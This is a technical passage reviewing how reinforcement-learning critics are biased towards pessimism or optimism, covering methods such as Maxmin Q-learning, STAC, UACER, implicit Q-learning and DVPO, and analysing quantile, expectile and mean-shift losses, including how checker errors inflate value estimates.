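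When μ was positive, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Maxmin with two to eight critics made slower progress towards it, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When μ was negative, double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin with larger N. Every method eventually found the best policy in this case. The paper gives μ as ±1 in the text and ±0.1 in the figure's caption. The smaller value is more plausible, because at μ = 1 no action in B could give a reward below 0.

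The results fit the argument about fresh interaction. Too much optimism delayed learning in the bad case, while too much pessimism led to a lasting mistake in the good one. This happened even though the agents took a random action 10% of the time and so still visited B occasionally.

A second experiment varied the reward noise in Mountain Car, where an agent has to drive a car out of a valley and receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Lan and colleagues replaced the fixed −1 with a normally distributed reward of the same mean. With little noise, Q-learning, double Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that averages estimates, and Maxmin performed about equally well. As the noise grew, Maxmin remained much more stable than the others. At a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning and the averaging version failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and double Q-learning still had runs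 of over 400 steps after many episodes.

In seven small games, a neural-network version of Maxmin matched or beat the alternatives, with N tuned for each game. In the two games where Lan and colleagues compared values of N directly, larger N slowed early learning but improved the final score. They suggest that the slower agents had explored more, although pessimism is usually expected to reduce exploration.

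Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, compares levels of pessimism more systematically. The algorithm, STAC, has one critic, which predicts both the mean and the standard deviation σ of its own training target. STAC subtracts βσ from the predicted mean, both in the critic's target and when training the actor. So β sets the level of pessimism, and the penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between critics. Özalp trained agents at five levels of β in nine simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. He also measured the signed value error, which is the critic's prediction minus the discounted return that the agent then collected. This error fell as β increased. The last column shows which sign of the error went with lower scores in each task.

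| Task | β = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Value error when scores were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 | Positive |
| BipedalWalker | 172 | 125 | 263 | 308 | 305 | Positive |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 62 | 119 | 43 | 0 | −60 | Negative |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 | Negative |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 | Positive |
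| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 | Positive |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 | Negative |
| Swimmer | 104 | 94 | 70 | 54 | 46 | Negative |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 | 5,842 | 5,795 | 5,539 | Positive |

Three tasks did best with no penalty, four with the smallest one, and two with a much larger one. Going from β = 0 to β = 0.5 tripled the score in Hopper but lowered it in LunarLander from near its best to below zero. The signs are only a rough summary, because some tasks do worse in both directions. Ant, for example, scored even lower at β = 0.5 than at β = 0. With five seeds, small differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance.

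Comparing the two walking tasks is especially informative because they use the same robot. The version with obstacles did best at β = 0.125 and the easier one at 0.375. Özalp suggests that most of the uncertainty in the easier task comes from the critic's approximation errors, which pessimism offsets. He suggests that more of it comes from the environment in the harder task, so a large penalty discourages exploration. He has no rule for choosing β in advance and treats the sign of the value error as a guide for adjusting it.

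Özalp also compared STAC with a version that takes the minimum of two critics instead of subtracting βσ. STAC scored higher in eight of the nine tasks, but he had chosen its β and dropout (regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network) separately for each task. With β fixed at 0.125 and the dropout used in the table, STAC beat the two-critic version in only five tasks. Its advantage may therefore come more from tuning the level of pessimism than from the kind of uncertainty it penalises.

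The kind of uncertainty being penalized affects what the agent finally learns, because a penalty for random outcomes does not fade as data arrive. Özalp tested this on a navigation task with a danger zone that carries a small chance of a large penalty. The route with the highest expected return goes through the zone. Agents with a higher β went around it, though he trained only one agent at each level of β. This detour may suit a designer who wants a cautious agent, but it gives up expected return if the aim is only to remove overestimation.

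### The case for optimism

The main objection to pessimism is that it can make an agent overlook a good action it has rarely tried. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two actions whose true values are 1 and 2. The critic overestimates the familiar first action by 0.01 and the unfamiliar second one by 0.1, and the uncertainty penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. The adjusted values are therefore 1.0 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks first, although Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalties reverse the order. The penalty on the second action would have to exceed 1.1 to do that. Moderate pessimism thus seems often harmless when one action is clearly better, and most harmful when the true values are close together or the penalty on unfamiliar actions is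 large.

In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019), Ciosek, Vuong and colleagues describe how a critic's error can sustain itself. If the lower of two critics has a false peak at some action, the actor moves towards that peak and its choices become less varied. The agent then stops trying the actions whose values are too low, so those estimates never improve. They call this pessimistic underexploration. They also note that the usual policy adds symmetric noise to its preferred action, so it samples equally in both directions even when it has already explored one of them well.

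Optimistic actor-critic uses two bounds on an action's value. It trains the critics and the actor on a lower bound, such as the minimum of the two critics, but collects data with a separate exploration policy. That policy shifts the actor's preferred action in the direction that most quickly increases an upper bound, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement. A limit on the shift keeps the new data close to what the actor would have produced. The agent can therefore try actions because they might be good without training its critics on optimistic estimates.

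*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) similarly separates exploration from value learning. Many earlier methods give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This raises the estimated value of an action only after the agent has tried it, so it does little to encourage a first visit. Wahab and colleagues wanted a bonus that is high before the first visit and falls to zero as the agent learns.

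They start with several random neural networks, fᵢ, which stay fixed. For each one they define an artificial reward,

rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γfᵢ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the main critic prefers in the next state. When these rewards are added up with discounting, all the later terms cancel and only fᵢ(s, a) remains. So fᵢ is the exact value function for the artificial reward, and a second network that learns this value function by bootstrapping has a known correct answer. The largest error across these learners is the bonus. The agent picks the action with the highest main estimate plus a multiple of the bonus, but the bonus never enters the main critic's targets.

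Wahab and colleagues first tested exploration without reward in Deepsea, a grid in which an agent acting at random almost never reaches the far corner. Their method visited every state at every grid size tested, including all 1,275 states of the size-50 grid. Bootstrapped DQN, which follows one randomly chosen value estimate for a whole episode, covered only the smaller grids, and the two methods based on reward bonuses covered none. A variant that learned the random networks directly, without bootstrapping, explored less, apparently because its errors disappeared too quickly.

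With rewards, the method learned fastest and reached the highest final score in four classic exploration tasks. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it consistently beat bootstrapped DQN, but the reward-bonus methods matched or slightly exceeded it in some games, and no method did well in Private Eye, one of the hardest to explore. Optimism thus helps most clearly in tasks where the agent has to take a long series of specific actions before it receives any reward.

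In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further and put optimism into the value targets. To learn a policy that copes with disturbances, they train a simulated robot against an adversary, a second agent that learns to push the robot off course. Each time the adversary improves, the values of the robot's actions change. Wu and colleagues argue that pessimism suits this setting poorly because it suppresses useful actions while the robot is still learning to respond.

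UACER trains five critics and uses their mean plus β times their standard deviation, both in the critics' targets and to train the actor. With the settings in the paper, β starts at 1 and decays to about 0.19 by the end of training. Wu and colleagues compared this with three pessimistic alternatives. One subtracted a decaying multiple of the standard deviation, another subtracted a growing multiple, and the third took the minimum of the five critics. The optimistic version performed best in all four tasks they tested. They also compared UACER with earlier methods by training a new adversary against each finished policy. UACER's average return was 97 in Hopper-Hop and 313 in Cheetah-Run, while the best earlier method reached 15 and 293. The earlier methods also lacked the five-critic ensemble, so the comparison with the pessimistic versions is better evidence for optimism itself.

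Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that their estimate converges to the true value if each critic is unbiased and has bounded variance. These conditions are not enough, because the critics' errors must also shrink. If five independent critics each keep an error variance of σ², their mean is typically off by about σ/√5 however long training lasts. The critics may also be biased, since they learn from targets that include the bonus. The case for UACER therefore rests on its experiments, which cover four tasks with five seeds each.

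### Setting a value to zero

Sometimes a simple conservative estimate works better than a learned one. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to operate apps on cloud-hosted Android phones, using PPO with token-level GAE. A language model judged whether each task had succeeded, so returns lay between 0 and 1. Some episodes ended early because of outside problems such as system crashes, so the algorithm needed a value for the unfinished part. The standard approach is to bootstrap from the critic, because a crash is not evidence that the agent was about to fail.

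Beechey and colleagues compared this with treating the interruption as the end of the episode and setting the future value to zero, the lowest possible return. The agent learned faster and reached a higher final success rate with the value set to zero. They suggest that a predictable pessimistic bias may be safer than an unreliable learned estimate.

Zero was probably also close to the true value, because Beechey and colleagues had chosen eight tasks on which the model initially had a low but non-zero success rate. If the true value at an interruption is 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.4, bootstrapping is off by 0.3 and zero is off by only 0.1. When a critic predicts too high, zero is the better estimate if the prediction is more than twice the true value. That becomes less likely as the agent improves. At a true value of 0.8, a critic that is off by 0.3 is more accurate than zero, which is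 off by 0.8.

A related experiment supports the view that the critic was the weak point. When the critic started with random predictions and the policy began learning immediately, the policy collapsed. Beechey and colleagues prevented this either by training the critic alone for the first 30 steps or by starting all its predictions at 0.1. The constant start allowed faster learning because the policy did not have to wait. Since 0.1 is a plausible success rate for these tasks, it is not clearly conservative or optimistic, and part of the benefit of setting values low here may come from setting them close to the truth.

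## Asymmetric losses on value errors

A designer can also make a single critic conservative or optimistic by changing its training loss. Squared error penalises a prediction that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low, and predicting the mean return minimises it. An asymmetric loss penalises errors in one direction more, so the critic's estimate settles above or below the mean. The distance from the mean depends on how much the returns vary, so reward noise can shift the estimate even when the noise averages to zero.

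In the earlier problem, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and the return Y is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The critic predicts a single number m, and its error on one attempt is u = Y − m. A positive error means the prediction was too low.

### The quantile loss

The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, grows in proportion to the error:

ρ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·|u| if u < 0.

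At τ = 0.9, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount. Raising m slightly adds 1 − τ to the loss for every return below m and saves τ for every return above it. If the returns are continuous, the two effects balance when

(1 − τ)·P(Y < m) = τ·P(Y > m),

which gives P(Y < m) = τ. The minimiser is therefore the quantile at τ. Only the number of returns on each side of m matters, and their distance from m has no effect.

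With returns of 0 and 1, there is usually no point of balance. For any m between 0 and 1, the expected loss is

0.3·τ(1 − m) + 0.7·(1 − τ)m = 0.3τ + (0.7 − τ)m,

which is a straight line in m. If τ is below 0.7, the line slopes up and the best prediction is 0. If τ is above 0.7, it slopes down and the best prediction is 1. At exactly 0.7 the line is flat, so every prediction from 0 to 1 is equally good. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, a survey of risk measures and the losses that go with them, define the quantile as an interval to allow for such cases.

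A single quantile therefore gives little information about a success probability. At τ = 0.5, the critic predicts 0 whether the model solves a problem 5% or 45% of the time. Distributional critics avoid this by learning quantiles at many levels and averaging them.

### The expectile loss

The expectile loss weights the two directions in the same way but squares the error:

L(u) = τ·u² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·u² if u < 0.

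Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ·E[(Y − m)₊] = (1 − τ)·E[(m − Y)₊].

An expectile depends on the distances between the estimate and the observed values. The estimate's average shortfall, weighted by τ, must equal its average excess, weighted by 1 − τ. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition always has exactly one solution, so an expectile never jumps as τ changes, though a quantile can.

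For a return that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes τp(1 − m) = (1 − τ)(1 − p)m, or

m/(1 − m) = τ/(1 − τ) × p/(1 − p).

The expectile loss multiplies the odds of success by τ/(1 − τ). If the probability of success is p = 0.3, the odds are 3 to 7. The 0.7-expectile multiplies them by 7/3, which gives even odds and a prediction of 0.5. The 0.9-expectile multiplies them by 9, which gives a prediction of 0.79.

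Grechuk and colleagues rearrange the condition into a form that shows where the extra value comes from. For τ above 0.5,

m = μ + (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) × E[(Y − m)₊],

where μ is the mean. In the example, this is 0.3 + (0.4/0.3) × 0.15 = 0.5. The second term is a bonus for returns above the prediction, and it is zero when the return is certain. If the returns are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expectile is μ + kσ, where k is about 0.34 at τ = 0.7 and 0.86 at τ = 0.9. Doubling the noise then doubles the bias.

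More data does not remove this bonus, because it comes from the variability of individual returns. Patel and colleagues use this property to train risk-sensitive agents. Their agents minimise costs, so a high expectile makes them cautious. In one example, an agent chooses between an action with an average cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another with an average cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two choices left, repeating the second action becomes better than repeating the first once the expectile level reaches about 0.77. When agents maximise rewards instead, a high expectile favours the more variable action.

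High expectiles are also harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues derive an upper bound on the squared error of an expectile estimated from a finite sample. For τ above 0.5, the bound contains the factor (τ/(1 − τ))², which is 5.4 at τ = 0.7 and 81 at τ = 0.9, compared with 1 for the mean (τ = 0.5). The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. For example, with a success probability of 0.1 and 100 attempts, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.03 and the estimated 0.9-expectile by about 0.08.

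### How optimism magnifies checker errors

Suppose that the model cannot solve a problem, but the checker accepts 10% of its wrong answers. A critic trained with squared error learns the false-positive rate, 0.1. A critic trained with a 0.9-expectile loss learns 0.5, as if the model solved the problem half the time. This is because the 0.9-expectile multiplies the odds of a reward by 9, from 1 to 9 to even odds. Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces a 0.9-expectile of 0.08.

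The inflation can change which option ranks highest. Suppose the alternative to the impossible problem is a task that reliably earns partial credit of 0.4. The mean ranks them correctly, with the impossible problem at 0.1 and the task at 0.4. The 0.9-expectile keeps the task at 0.4 because its return is certain, but raises the impossible problem to 0.5 and so wrongly ranks it first.

A pessimistic loss amplifies the effect of false negatives. If the model always solves a problem but the checker rejects 10% of its answers, the 0.1-expectile of the reward is 0.5, although the true success probability is 1.

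Checker errors change a quantile abruptly rather than gradually. For the impossible problem, every quantile below τ = 0.9 is 0 and every quantile above it is 1. A critic trained at τ = 0.8 therefore predicts 0 despite the false positives, while one trained at τ = 0.95 predicts certain success. False positives on an impossible problem have no effect on the τ-quantile as long as their rate is below 1 − τ. But if the rate rises during training from just below that threshold to just above it, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1.

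### The mean-shift penalty

For each sampled state, the mean-shift penalty in DVPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, equals

(mean of the target distribution − mean of the predicted distribution)₊,

and DVPO multiplies it by a weight of 0.2. If the target mean were the true expected return, the penalty would only correct underestimation.

In training, however, each target comes from a single sampled solution. DVPO computes its targets with a version of GAE that works on quantiles. When λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's predictions cancel and every quantile of the target equals the observed return, so the target mean is either 0 or 1. A critic that correctly predicts 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.7 after every success, while failures incur no penalty to push its prediction back down. The average penalty per attempt is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, even though the critic does not underestimate the expected return.

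A simplified model shows how far this moves the prediction. Combine half the squared error with w times the shortfall:

L(m) = E[½(Y − m)² + w(Y − m)₊].

The derivative is m − μ − w·P(Y > m), and setting it to zero gives

m = μ + w·P(Y > m).

With w = 0.2 and μ = 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. (Using the whole squared error instead of half of it would halve the increase, giving an estimate of 0.33.) For 0/1 returns, the penalty makes the estimate 1 + w times the success probability, up to a maximum of 1. At w = 0.2, the estimate reaches 1 at a success probability of 5/6, so the critic predicts certain success for every easier problem. These figures are for the simplified loss. DVPO uses a quantile loss instead of squared error and has six further terms, some of which lower the estimate.

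The next table compares the predictions that minimise each loss. The first column of numbers is for the impossible problem, which has a false-positive rate of 0.1.

| Loss | Reward probability 0.1 | Reward probability 0.3 | Reward probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
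| Expectile, τ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Half squared error plus mean-shift penalty, w = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 |

The penalty is mild compared with a high expectile. Its bonus depends on how often returns exceed the prediction, while the expectile's bonus also depends on how far they exceed it. The penalty therefore never adds more than w, however noisy the returns are, and it adds about w/2 when the noise is wide and symmetric.

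Averaging several attempts before applying the penalty helps little. If each target in the example were the average of 100 attempts at the same problem, the estimate would still be 0.34. The averages would be much closer to 0.3, but small errors would still move the estimate because the penalty's push does not weaken as the shortfall shrinks.

Under noisy targets, the penalty therefore adds upward bias even where there was no underestimation to correct. This bias is useful if something else lowers the estimate by a similar amount. Zhu and colleagues' loss has a term that lowers the estimate by giving extra weight to the low quantiles. Taking the minimum of several critics would also lower it. In Zhu and colleagues' ablation, adding the penalty raised average accuracy only slightly, from 38.42% to 38.65%.

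The penalty can also offset false negatives. The rule-based checker described earlier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so a critic would learn a value of 0.269 for a problem with a true success probability of 0.3. In the simplified model, a weight of 0.2 raises this value to 0.32, which is slightly too high but closer to 0.3. The same weight would exactly offset a false-negative rate of one in six.

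Grechuk and colleagues describe an alternative for designers who want a fixed shift. Their biased-mean loss has its minimum at μ + x for any chosen x, whatever the shape of the distribution. It compares the average shortfall with the average excess, so it must be computed over a group of returns rather than as a penalty on each one.

### Implicit Q-learning

An optimistic loss has so far seemed useful mainly for offsetting some other bias, but in offline reinforcement learning it can also estimate the value of the best recorded action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) does this with an upper expectile and never evaluates actions missing from the dataset, whereas conservative Q-learning lowers their values.

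Suppose that in some state, 30% of the recorded actions are action A, which always gives a return of 1, and 70% are action B, which always gives 0. The average return is 0.3, but an agent can get 1 by always choosing A. The expectile of these returns is 0.5 at τ = 0.7, 0.79 at τ = 0.9 and 0.98 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the value of the best action in the data. This optimism is justified because the agent controls which action it takes.

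Now suppose that the dataset contains only one action, which leads to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. The returns look the same as before, so an expectile loss applied to them produces the same 0.5, 0.79 and 0.98. But no policy based on these data can have an expected return above 0.3, because the returns of 1 are due to chance rather than a better action.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) separates the two cases by training two kinds of network. The first, Q(s, a), learns the value of each recorded action with ordinary squared error:

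E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²].

The second, V(s), learns an upper expectile of those values across the recorded actions:

E[L(Q(s, a) − V(s))],

where L is the expectile loss. Q averages over chance outcomes before V looks for the best action. In the example with one action, Q is 0.3, and since there are no other actions to compare it with, V is also 0.3. With actions A and B, Q is 1 and 0, and V rises towards 1.

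The policy then learns by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(β(Q − V)). At τ = 0.7, V is 0.5, so the advantage Q − V is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With β = 3, each recorded instance of A gets about 20 times as much weight as an instance of B.

This protection against luck works only if Q averages over outcomes. If each state-action pair appears once and the network is flexible enough to memorise its return, Q will be close to 1 for the lucky actions and close to 0 for the others. The expectile then favours the lucky actions as if they were better. IQL uses the lower of two Q-networks, which reduces the problem only if the networks have not memorised the same lucky returns. The risk would be considerable for a critic that evaluates each next token in a large set of model-written solutions, because long texts rarely repeat word for word.

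Averaging does not correct a systematic error either. Suppose that all ten recorded actions in a state are worthless and equally common, but the checker always accepts one particular action and rejects the rest. That action's average reward stays at 1 however much data is collected. The 0.9-expectile across the actions is 0.5, as in the impossible problem, and it approaches 1 as τ increases.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL with random outcomes in a small U-shaped maze. At each step, the agent had a 25% chance of landing in a random state instead of the one it had chosen. The dataset contained one optimal route and 99 routes of random actions. A method that evaluated the average recorded behaviour and then made a single improvement to it learned values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 learned values close to optimal, so its two-network design handled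 this kind of randomness.

The IQL experiments also used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. In its AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, and the harder datasets contain few or no good routes from start to finish. An agent has to combine parts of different routes, which requires knowing the best continuation from each point. IQL scored 378 in total across six AntMaze datasets, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning and 125 for a method that improves only once on the average behaviour. On nine locomotion datasets, which contain many nearly optimal runs, the three methods scored about the same, with totals of 692, 699 and 685 respectively.

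The best level of optimism also differed. Kostrikov and colleagues set the expectile τ to 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion. They found high expectiles crucial in the mazes but noted that optimisation gets harder as τ approaches 1. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high expectile reduced IQL's total score by 16.2%.

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses this kind of critic, combining an expectile level of typically 0.7 with the minimum of two Q-networks. It describes the resulting values as more conservative, which makes sense relative to a maximum over all actions, including those missing from the data, although a 0.7-expectile lies above the average value of the recorded actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, draws the same lesson from IQL, that an agent can improve on its dataset without maximising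 over unsupported actions.

IQL no longer has the best scores. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.4, 49.6 and 101.0 for its own method on three datasets for a running robot, compared with 48.3, 44.5 and 94.7 for IQL. That method changes how the agent represents and selects actions, so the comparison does not show that the expectile limited IQL's performance.

### Quantiles or expectiles

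A high quantile could also stand in for the best outcome in a dataset. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in a setting where the difference matters more than in IQL. In return-conditioned supervised learning, a model learns to predict which action was taken in a state, given the return that followed. A designer then asks the model for the action that goes with a high return. Asking for a return that no recorded run achieved takes the model outside its training data, so Liu and colleagues estimate the highest return achieved from each state.

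In an example from Liu and colleagues, three recorded runs continue from the same point with returns of 10, 16 and 35. If the runs are equally common, the 0.9-quantile is 35, which is the right return to request. The 0.9-expectile is 31, a return that none of the runs produced, and Liu and colleagues prove that expectile regression can fail for this reason. The practical damage depends on how the model responds to a request for 31, and a neural network may well choose the same action as it would for 35.

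They also argue that squared errors make expectiles less robust to noise in the returns. Suppose a recording error turns the 35 into 350. The 0.6-quantile stays at 16, because only the order of the returns matters, but the 0.6-expectile rises from 22 to 157. Clipping or bounding the rewards removes much of this difference. When every return is 0 or 1, no single error can be very large, so a quantile is robust only in that it ignores errors that are rare enough.

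A theorem in the paper states that if the best return from a state occurs with probability at least c, any quantile level above 1 − c/2 gives that return exactly, given enough data. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, where a high return always reflects good actions. With a noisy checker, the highest return may be a false positive, and a level high enough to capture a rare success will also capture an equally rare error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that return-conditioned methods can fail in stochastic environments, and regard this as an open problem.

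An experiment in a simple maze supports the link between the rarity of successful routes and the level the agent needs. When 10% of the recorded routes reached the goal, a level of 0.95 let the agent combine routes successfully, but 0.85 did not. When only 1% reached the goal, the agent needed 0.99, and 0.90 failed.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, quantile regression had the higher total score at every level tested.

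| Level | Expectile total | Quantile total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 521 | 559 |
| 0.99 | 588 | 602 |
| 0.999 | 586 | 623 |

At the highest level, the expectile version stopped improving, which Liu and colleagues attribute to extreme outliers. This fits their argument about robustness, but they did not vary the amount of reward noise, so the experiment does not test it directly. Most of the gap at 0.999 came from two datasets on which scores varied widely between the five random seeds. The advantage also disappeared when they replaced the simple policy network with a Decision Transformer, a larger model that also reads the preceding steps, and both totals were 688.

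Kostrikov and colleagues report the opposite preference for IQL, finding that expectiles worked somewhat better than quantiles and were easier to add to code that already used squared error. The two findings are compatible because IQL needs a value between the average and the best action, whether or not any recorded action has exactly that value. IQL also applies its expectile to Q-values, where some of the noise has already been averaged out, whereas Liu and colleagues fit raw returns.

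When a critic learns a whole return distribution, the policy update loses most of the robustness of a single quantile if it averages all the quantiles. For the impossible problem, that average is 0.1, the same as the ordinary mean.

Such critics may learn expectiles instead of quantiles. Zhu and colleagues use a Huber version of the quantile loss, which squares errors up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. When returns are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between them, no error exceeds 1, so a loss with a threshold of 1 would square every error and the critic would learn expectiles. The average of evenly spaced expectiles generally differs from the mean. With ten levels, it is 0.36 at a success probability of 0.3, 0.64 at 0.7, and 0.18 for the impossible problem. A loss that treats high and low levels symmetrically can therefore make the critic overestimate hard problems and underestimate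 easy ones, unless its threshold is small compared with the rewards.

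## Language-model critics that treat the two tails differently

DVPO, which Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025, combines many of the devices described so far. Its critic predicts a return distribution, averages several sets of estimates, and trains on a loss with both conservative and optimistic terms. They argue that pessimistic critics stay stable under noisy rewards but discard evidence of good outcomes, so the policy generalises poorly. DVPO therefore narrows the lower tail of the predicted distribution to dampen noise and widens the upper tail to preserve exploration. After training on science questions, DVPO scored 2.3 percentage points higher than PPO on average. It is unclear whether the treatment of the tails produced this lead, because the policy update uses only the mean of the distribution.

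### From 600 quantiles to one advantage

For each token, DVPO's critic runs the text through one shared network and passes the result to three small output networks, called heads. Each head predicts 200 quantiles, at levels j/200 from 0.005 to 1, and the critic averages the three predictions at each level. Standard quantile regression uses the midpoints of equal intervals, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching* (2020) describes, so its highest level is below 1. At level 1, the quantile loss is zero when the prediction is too high, so the loss alone never lowers DVPO's top quantile.

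DVPO then applies GAE to each quantile separately. If θₜ,ⱼ is the predicted quantile j at step t, its advantage is

Aₜ,ⱼ = rₜ + γθₜ₊₁,ⱼ − θₜ,ⱼ + γλAₜ₊₁,ⱼ.

The critic's training target for that quantile is θₜ,ⱼ + Aₜ,ⱼ. PPO's usual clipped objective uses the average of the 200 advantages to update the policy.

GAE only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, so it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after it. Write V̄ₜ for the average of the predicted quantiles at step t, and Āₜ for the average advantage. Averaging both sides gives

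Āₜ = rₜ + γV̄ₜ₊₁ − V̄ₜ + γλĀₜ₊₁,

which is ordinary GAE with V̄ as the critic. Take the three-step solution from the first section, where the mean prediction rose from 0.3 to 0.6 after the first step. Suppose that a critic with only two quantiles predicts 0 and 0.6 at the start, then 0.2 and 1. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, the two advantages are +0.2 and +0.4. Their average is +0.3, exactly what the means alone would give.

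A penalty on a tail can therefore affect the policy in only two ways. It can change the mean, or it can change the shared network so that the mean becomes more accurate. The second is plausible, since a network that has to predict extra detail may learn better internal features, but it doesn't require treating the upper and lower tails differently.

### The eight loss terms

In the table, θ stands for the predicted quantiles and θ′ for their targets. The lower and upper tails are the 20 lowest and 20 highest quantiles, each covering a tenth of the distribution. The function ρⱼ is the Huber version of the quantile loss at level j/200, and (x)₊ is again the positive part of x. Δ²θⱼ = θⱼ₊₁ − 2θⱼ + θⱼ₋₁ measures how sharply the quantile curve bends.

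| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | mean of ρⱼ(θ′ⱼ − θⱼ) | 1 | Fit every quantile |
| Risk weighting | the same, with more weight on low levels | 0.3 | Resist noisy low rewards |
| Lower-tail calibration | (mean θ′ − mean θ)² in the lower tail | 0.5 | Stabilise the worst outcomes |
| Upper-tail calibration | (mean θ′ − mean θ)² in the upper tail | 0.3 | Keep high outcomes accurate |
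| Mean-shift penalty | (mean θ′ − mean θ)₊ over all quantiles | 0.2 | Prevent persistent underestimation |
| Tail variance | (Var θ − Var θ′)₊ in the lower tail, plus (Var θ′ − Var θ)₊ in the upper | 0.1 | Narrow the lower tail, keep the upper one wide |
| Curvature | (mean Δ²θ)₊ in the lower tail, plus (−mean Δ²θ)₊ in the upper | 0.2 | Bend the lower tail down and the upper one up |
| Head agreement | squared distance between heads, averaged over pairs | 0.1 | Make the three heads consistent |

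The table follows the paper's pseudocode, which differs from the printed equations in two places. One is the curvature equation, which applies both parts to the lower tail. Since (x)₊ + (−x)₊ is the absolute value of x, that version would penalise any average bend in the lower tail and none in the upper tail. The paper's text describes a concave lower tail and a convex upper tail, so the equation is probably a misprint.

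The other discrepancy could matter more. As printed, the two tail-calibration terms divide a squared sum by the number of quantiles in the tail, which makes them 20 times as large as in the pseudocode. This would be equivalent to raising their weights in the table from 0.5 and 0.3 to 10 and 6, and they would dominate the loss.

Fewer of these terms are asymmetric than the paper's description suggests. The curvature term is symmetric, and a normal distribution already satisfies it in both tails. Four features treat the low and high tails differently: the risk weighting, the unequal calibration weights, the mean-shift penalty and the tail-variance term.

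Of these terms, only tail calibration and the mean-shift penalty directly push the mean up or down. When targets are noisy, the mean-shift penalty by itself settles above the expected return. The tail-variance term moves quantiles towards or away from their own average, so the upward and downward moves cancel. The moves from the curvature term also cancel, because its coefficients 1, −2 and 1 add up to zero. Risk weighting multiplies a quantile's loss by a constant, which doesn't change the best prediction for that quantile. It lowers the estimate only by limiting how far other terms pull the low quantiles up.

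### When every target equals the reward

λ strongly affects how the tail terms behave, but Zhu and colleagues do not state which value they used. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models rely on the full observed return, so λ = 1 is a plausible guess. If γ is also 1, all 200 targets equal the final reward R, as in the earlier analysis of the mean-shift penalty.

The targets have no variance in that case, so the upper-tail part of the variance term, (0 − Var θ)₊, is always 0. The only component designed to keep the upper tail wide therefore has no effect. The lower-tail part penalizes any spread.

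The meaning of tail calibration also changes, because it now compares each tail's average with R by squared error, which pulls both tails towards the expected return. On the problem with success probability 0.3, adding tail calibration to the quantile loss, with the pseudocode's weights and without the other terms, moves the tail averages from 0 and 1 to roughly 0.24 and 0.35, both near the mean. The printed version of the formula would bring them closer still.

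When λ is below 1, the targets also include the critic's predictions at later tokens, so they have some spread and the upper-tail penalty can have an effect. But DVPO then has a different problem, because it compares each predicted quantile only with the target of the same index. The usual method, as in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), samples the predicted and target quantiles independently.

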